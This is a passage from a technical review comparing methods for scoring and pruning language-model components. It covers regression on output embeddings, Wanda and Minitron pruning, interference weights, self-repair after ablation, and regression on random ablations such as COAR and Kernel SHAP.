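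Removing dimensions exactly over thousands of positions would take more computation than fitting the regression, but the difference matters little because a modern graphics card performs trillions of operations per second.

The regression saves work when it can be fitted without running the model. Cho and colleagues also fitted slopes to token counts from Pythia's training text, which requires only the counts and the output embedding. This could provide a quick first ranking of dimensions for a model too large to run. But the ranking would describe how the embedding encodes word frequency, and we would need hidden states to check whether it matches the effects of removal. Regression could also save work in earlier layers, where each exact removal requires another run, if fitting it to removal experiments reduced the number of runs needed.

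### Pruning measures

Engineers who shrink models also need to rank components. The oldest approach removes the smallest weights. *Wanda++* (2025) explains that this assumes the inputs to those weights have similar sizes. That is often untrue of output dimensions, where a few outlier coordinates are much larger than the rest.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input over a sample of text. At the output layer, the score for the weight between dimension i and token w would be |E[w,i]| times the size of h[i] over the sample. Wanda compares weights within each output, so it could remove different dimensions for different tokens. To score a whole dimension, we can multiply the root mean square of column i of E by the root mean square of h[i]. Unlike the regression slope, this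 product stays the same if we enlarge the column and shrink h[i] by the same factor.

Minitron, a pruning method from NVIDIA, removes whole embedding channels. A channel is one coordinate of the vectors that pass through all the layers, so removing it affects the entire network as well as the output embedding. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports that the method needs only a small sample of text and no gradients. NVIDIA used this approach to prune embedding channels and feed-forward neurons in a production model, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025).

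The formula differs between versions. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) averages the absolute activation in each layer, squares the averages and adds them up across layers. *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds up the absolute values of the normalized activations. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) gives a formula without absolute values, which averages the activations over the positions in each text, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared averages across texts. If the formula does keep the signs, this version is the most similar to the regression score, because positive and negative values can cancel within a text. Applied to the last layer alone, it would largely reflect the size of the mean hidden state.

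*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the original Minitron paper, includes SliceGPT among its baselines. SliceGPT rotates the hidden states onto their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and removes those with the least variation, so it does not assume that the original coordinates are the right units. But a direction with little variation can still matter if the output embedding amplifies it strongly, so at the output layer we would also need to consider the weights.

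The table compares these methods for one output dimension, or one direction in the case of slicing. The third column gives the computation each method needs at each position in GPT-2, beyond running the model.

| Method | Score | Extra work per position | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression slope | Size of the fitted slope | None, but one fit of about 30 billion products | Variation between contexts and spread of the column |
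| Gradient × activation | h[i]·(E[w,i] − m) | 39 million products | Saturation; signed scores cancel in averages |
| Integrated gradients | h[i]·(E[w,i] − m̄) | 39 million products and about 50 softmaxes | Choice of baseline |
| Exact removal | KL or change in loss | 39 to 77 million products and 39 million exponentials | Interactions between dimensions |
| Approximate cost | Average of ½·h[i]²·v | 77 million products | Large effects |
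| Weight size | Root mean square of the column | None | Activations |
| Wanda, for whole columns | Column size × size of h[i] | 768 products | Flat columns and token probabilities |
| Minitron, last layer only | Average of the absolute value of h[i] | 768 additions | Output weights |
| Principal-component slicing | Variation of hidden states along a direction | About 600,000 products | Output weights |

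### Could the regression prune more accurately?

Cho and colleagues suggest that their method could prune more accurately than random or unsupervised methods because the slopes provide supervision, but they did not run this comparison. The supervision comes from averaged probabilities, which do not show how each dimension changes individual predictions.

An example shows why an unsupervised measure could do better. Dimensions A, B and C are the same as before, with columns that average zero. Dimension D has the same hidden-state values as A, but its column is nearly constant, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.0001. The activation sizes are calculated on the assumption that each coordinate is normally distributed.

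| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression slope | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Weight size | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average activation size (Minitron) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Activation size × weight size (Wanda) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.01 |
| The same with columns centered | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Approximate cost of removal, in nats | 0.0202 | 0.0802 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |

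The slope wrongly ties D with A at the top and B with C at the bottom. Minitron's measure also ranks A and D above B, but it places B well above C. Wanda orders A, B and C correctly but gives D much too high a score. Subtracting each column's mean before applying Wanda gives the right order for all four, because half the square of the resulting score approximates the damage done by removing the dimension. This agreement depends on weighting the column's spread by the model's predicted probabilities instead of weighting the whole vocabulary equally.

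This example does not show which measure would work best on a real model. The best large comparison of such rankings covers other layers. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the output units of the attention and feed-forward layers in five models, then removed units from the highest-ranked down and from the lowest-ranked up. The table gives the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B after they removed 30% of its units. Relevance propagation passes credit backward through the network using rules specific to each kind of operation.

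| Ranking | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda, adapted to whole units | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 |

Gradient-based rankings were far better at finding units the model could do without. But every ranking produced a large gap between removing units in ascending and descending order of importance, even mean activation and Wanda, which ranked essential units as unimportant. Cho and colleagues inferred faithfulness from the same kind of gap. Their ascending curve was much flatter than the one for mean activation here, so their evidence is stronger than the gap alone.

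Consistency between samples was also a misleading guide to faithfulness. Rankings by mean activation from 8 and 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.913 for relevance propagation. Cho and colleagues found that two passages were enough to estimate slopes for steering, which suggests that the slopes are stable, but a stable ranking is not necessarily faithful.

We can't conclude from this comparison that gradients would beat the regression at the output layer. Eswar and colleagues excluded the output embedding and ranked units from all the other layers together, so a method could do well by selecting the right layers, which offers no advantage within the output layer. When they removed random units, but as many from each layer as relevance propagation had selected, perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for the units the method itself selected. The same control for integrated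 gradients gave 1,301, much worse than that method's own selection but still far better than Wanda.

Minitron's commercial use is not strong evidence for its ranking either, because developers retrain the pruned models. Taghibakhshi and colleagues used about 160 billion training tokens to reduce a 30-billion-parameter model to versions with 23 and 12 billion. They also used a trained component to set the size of each part, and favored smaller networks that would learn well after pruning over those with the lowest initial loss. A ranking can help find such networks without matching what the original model relies on.

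To test the claim by Cho and colleagues, researchers could rank GPT-J's dimensions by regression slope, by centered Wanda score, by the effect of exactly removing each one, and at random. They could then remove 30% of the dimensions according to each ranking and average the KL divergence over individual positions.

### Interference weights

An Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), tested a version of the approximate cost on far more components. The researchers expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into 331 million "virtual weights", each describing the direct effect of one unit (a token, position, learned feature or output logit) on another.

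Each virtual weight has two scores, effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is half the average variance of the weight's contributions to the logits, with the variance computed under the model's predictions. For an output dimension, those contributions are h[i]·E[w,i], so effectiveness is the average of ½·h[i]²·v, where v is the variance of E[w,i] under the same predictions. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse.

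A large virtual weight was not necessarily useful. Among the weights from the token "IN" to output tokens, the largest favored "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text, so it could only make predictions worse. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

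Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Ranking by weight size did much worse. These results are good evidence that the approximate score can guide large removals, even though it rates each component separately.

The 70% figure refers to virtual weights in the expanded model, so it does not mean that a model could lose 70% of its output dimensions. The remaining 30% of virtual weights still outnumber the original parameters by about 34 to 1. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the original parameter count, performance suffered badly. A virtual weight is also a product of several matrices, so removing one does not correspond to any single edit of the original model. An output dimension is a much larger unit that affects every token's logit.

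Output dimensions are also less likely than individual virtual weights to be harmful overall. Training can adjust the scale of a whole output column, and at the best scale, removing the column cannot lower the average loss on the training text. Individual weights in the column may still do harm as side effects of useful ones, because training cannot adjust each virtual weight separately.

### Benchmarks of unit attribution

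Recent benchmarks compare methods for finding the parts of a model that carry out a task. One of them, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), covers four tasks and five models. Part of it tests whether a method can find a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections sufficient for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the score for this test as the area under a faithfulness curve across circuits of different sizes. The best methods used attribution or learned masks, which are switches trained to keep the necessary components.

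*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reached first place with a learned mask, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. At each training step, the method keeps a random number of the highest-ranked components and replaces the others with values from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original prediction. This trains one ranking to work at many circuit sizes, whereas a regression slope is not fitted to do this.

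Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark's faithfulness measure has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor results at others. Large circuits also contribute most of the area under the faithfulness curve, and a random ranking scores about 0.25 because performance recovers as the circuit includes more of the model. They therefore added a measure that gives small circuits more weight.

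We cannot tell from these results how the regression score would perform. The circuits consist mainly of attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the connections between them, and the extensions add neurons and sparse autoencoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) comes closer by including coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector that becomes the hidden state after the final normalization. But it uses integrated gradients throughout, so it compares kinds of units instead of ways to score them.

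The benchmarks also measure importance for particular tasks, such as arithmetic or choosing the right name in a sentence. The regression gives an output dimension the same score for every task, so it could rank dimensions well for general text and still do poorly on these benchmarks. The learned-mask method, adapted to general text, would be a stronger baseline. With saved hidden states, each training step would need only the output layer, and training could identify which dimensions can be removed together.

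## Can the same regression score units in earlier layers?

Cho and colleagues suggest that regression slopes could also score other parts of a network that a simple statistical model links directly to the output. They provide a test of this idea by also regressing averaged token probabilities on the input embedding, the matrix that turns text into vectors for the first layer.

### A good fit far from the output

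The input-side regression fits surprisingly well. Adjusted R² was 0.814 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.658 for GPT-J, although 32 layers in Pythia and 28 in GPT-J lie between these vectors and the output. (Only untied models can provide this evidence, because in tied models such as GPT-2 the two matrices are the same.)

The slopes of this regression can't be causal effects. A model uses the input vector of *Paris* only when *Paris* appears in the text, to help predict what comes next. The averaged probability of *Paris* measures how strongly the model predicts *Paris* itself. Suppose *Paris* never appears in the text sample and one input dimension has a slope of −0.5. This slope implies that raising that coordinate of *Paris* by 1 would make the word 1.65 times as probable. In an untied model, the edit would change nothing because the model never uses the vector.

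Token frequency more plausibly affects both sides of the regression, the input vectors and the predicted probabilities. Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token appears as input, so common tokens get far more updates than rare ones. Training also makes the model predict common tokens more often. The vectors and the probabilities would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

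Probes have a similar problem. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a probe for grammatical category may depend on word identity instead, because many words nearly always belong to one category. They therefore reverse the regression and reconstruct a model's activations from several sets of features at once, such as words, syntax and speaker identity. Leaving out one set shows how much it adds to the others. They acknowledge that this method is still observational, so it can't show what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

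Adding token frequency as a predictor wouldn't settle the question for embeddings either. Averaged probabilities are so close to corpus frequencies that the slopes would probably shrink for both the input and output embeddings, even though the output embedding does help produce the probabilities. A better test, which Cho and colleagues don't report running, would be to zero each of Pythia-2.8B's 2,560 input columns in turn, rerun the model and compare the damage to its predictions with the slopes.

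### Why the derivation stops at the last layer

At the output layer, each token has its own weight for every dimension, and its logit is a weighted sum of the dimensions. A neuron inside the network has no such weights, but we can construct them by multiplying the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream by the output embedding. This gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit, before normalization.

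The regression still couldn't determine a score for any neuron in GPT-2's last feed-forward block. The block has 3,072 neurons, but their constructed columns are all mixtures of the same 768 columns of the output embedding, so infinitely many sets of slopes would fit equally well. The same problem can affect the last layer of other networks. For example, an image classifier with 2,048 final features and 1,000 classes has fewer cases than predictors. The method therefore needs more outputs than units, as well as a one-step link.

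In earlier layers, the effect of one unit depends on the values of others. Suppose a later neuron takes input from units a and b, and outputs a + b − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. If a and b are both 1, setting either one to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. If both are 0.4, the output is already 0, and setting either one to 0 changes nothing. The average value of a therefore doesn't determine its average effect.

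Normalization adds another complication, because removing one part rescales everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula for removing an attention head whose output goes straight to the final normalization:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)

Here S and S′ are the normalization's divisors before and after the removal, and the direct effect is the head's own contribution to the logit. If the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, because the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

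Rushing and Nanda studied one head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. S/S′ was greater than 1 on all of these tokens when they zeroed the head, and on 91% of them when they replaced its output with values from other text. Across several models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication because the effect varies so much.

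### Later layers that compensate

Later layers also respond to a removal. In a 7-billion-parameter model, *The Hydra Effect* found that removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the predicted token's logit. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was near the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

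Rushing and Nanda found that models compensate for the removal of a single head on ordinary text, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that the compensation was unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for over half of the margin between the two answers. They shifted these neurons' activations step by step toward the values for the opposite statement, rather than only deleting the neurons. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the shift, 52 by opposing the main neurons and 16 by reinforcing them. Lines fitted at three shift sizes predicted the results at two others, with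 R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the models.

On this account, the 52 opposing units always have an opposing effect, and a deletion only weakens it. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization. Their evidence for proportional responses is good within the normal range of activations, but it comes mostly from one narrow task and from units whose output favored or suppressed words for truth or falsity. The account doesn't yet explain the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

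Even when a later part of the model compensates for an early part in exact proportion, a single score for the early part is ambiguous. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early part adds some amount to a logit and a later part subtracts 70% of whatever the early part added. If the amount is 1, removing the early part lowers the logit by 0.3, and removing the later part raises it by 0.7. Removing both lowers it by 0.3, but the sum of the separate effects is a rise of 0.4. The early part's score could reasonably be 1 or 0.3, depending on whether the later part's output is held fixed or allowed to change when the early part is removed.

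### Regression on random ablations

A regression can still estimate causal effects in earlier layers if researchers remove units and fit the regression to the model's resulting outputs. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), does this for input features. Each case is a pattern of ones and zeros showing which features are kept, and the target is the model's output for that pattern. With suitable weights on the cases, the coefficients equal the features' Shapley values.

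*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives the weight of a pattern that keeps n of d features as

(d − 1) ÷ (C·n·(d − n))

where C is the number of ways to choose n features from d. With ten features, a pattern that keeps one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a pattern that keeps five. The fitted formula must also match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains.

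*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applies the same idea to the parts of a network. Its method, COAR, makes many copies of a model, each with a few percent of its parts, chosen at random, set to zero, and runs them on one example. A linear regression then predicts the output from which parts each copy kept. The output is usually the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other answers.

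The researchers tested the coefficients by using them to predict the outputs of new copies with other random parts removed. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

| Model | Parts | Copies per example | Share removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
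| GPT-2 (stories) | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (yes-or-no questions) | 55,552 blocks of weight vectors | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

For ResNet-50, adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of only 0.34. Single ablations measure each filter with all the others in place, but each test copy lacked about 1,100 filters. COAR's coefficients come from copies with the same share of filters removed as the test copies, and they become less accurate when that share changes. In ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share rose from 10% to 15%.

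These predictions are useful, but a correlation of 0.65 means the linear formula accounts for less than half of the variation in ResNet-50's output. Shah and colleagues also caution that setting a part to zero pushes later activations outside their normal range, so the coefficients describe the effect of that particular intervention.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats linear approximation as a separate family of methods for scoring components, alongside perturbation and gradients. COAR and the regression on output embeddings both fit linear formulas, but to very different data:

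| | Cho and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A token in the vocabulary | A copy of the model with some parts removed |
| Predictors | The token's embedding coordinates | Whether each part is present |
| Target | Negative log of averaged probability | Output on one example |
| What determines the predictors | Training | Random choice |
| Meaning of a coefficient | Estimate of a mean hidden-state coordinate, with its sign reversed | Average effect of keeping a part |

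COAR's coefficients are causal because it chooses at random which parts each copy loses. Token frequency has no influence on that choice, so it can't produce the coefficients. Slopes on the output embedding rely on the softmax derivation instead, and slopes on the input embedding have neither random choice nor that derivation to support them.

Scoring GPT-2 by regression on 1,000 stories took 200,000 runs per story, or 200 million in total, about three times as many as removing each of its 64,512 parts once would have taken. For image models, Shah and colleagues could reduce the number of copies two- to fivefold with little loss of accuracy, so regression might sometimes need fewer runs than single ablations. Its main benefit is that it more accurately predicts the effect of removing many parts together.

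### Two units that do the same job

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a logit 5 higher than a rival answer's. Either unit A or unit B is enough to supply 4 of that gap, and having both adds nothing more. Unit C independently supplies the remaining 1. Removing only A or only B leaves the gap at 5, but removing both reduces it to 1.

| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Predicted cost of removing A and B |
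|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regression, 10% removed at random | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Regression, 50% removed at random | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Removing A matters only in copies that also lack B. If each unit has a 10% chance of removal, B is missing from a tenth of the copies, so A's coefficient is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. At a 50% chance, it is 2. A ranks below C when the chance of removal is under 25% and above C when it is higher. Scores fitted to copies that lost 2.5% of their units are therefore not a reliable guide for pruning 40% of a model.

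The last two methods correctly predict the damage from removing both A and B, but they wrongly predict damage of 2 from removing A alone. No pair of scores can predict every case correctly. The regression fits perfectly if we add a term that applies only when both units are missing.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2. When the model completes a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads help supply the correct name, *Mary*. Removing all three changed the name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28 logits, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

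Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores find the backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablation scored 0.60, and the best attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.67. Their own method, which compares the effect of removing each head before and after the three main heads are removed, scored 0.94. It works only if researchers know which main heads to remove. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the method's score fell to 0.40.

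They also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a useless part. A regression fitted only to the intact model would also be unable to tell the two apart. COAR can detect such a backup, but only from copies that happen to lack the main parts as well. If three particular parts must all be missing and each copy loses 2.5% of its parts, about one copy in 64,000 will lack all three.

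### Adding interactions to the regression

Shah and colleagues suggested replacing the linear formula with decision trees or other nonlinear models. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, did this by fitting a series of small decision trees to randomly ablated inputs or models and extracting the most important interactions. They applied the method to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using accuracy on multiple-choice history questions as the target. In each of three groups of layers, keeping the heads the method selected gave higher accuracy than keeping those chosen by linear regression or by the best of 5,000 random selections.

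Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three. Linear scores may therefore be least reliable near the output, at least for attention heads. Butler and colleagues note that their trees work best when the units in a large interaction also have smaller individual effects. The redundant pair above meets this condition when half the units are removed at random, but two units that matter only together might not.

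These methods still require a lot of computation because most of them score one example at a time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces this computation for input sources by learning a formula that predicts ablation effects from attention weights and applies to new examples. To get one general score per internal unit, researchers would still have to average the squares or absolute values of its scores over many examples, as with gradient scores, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.
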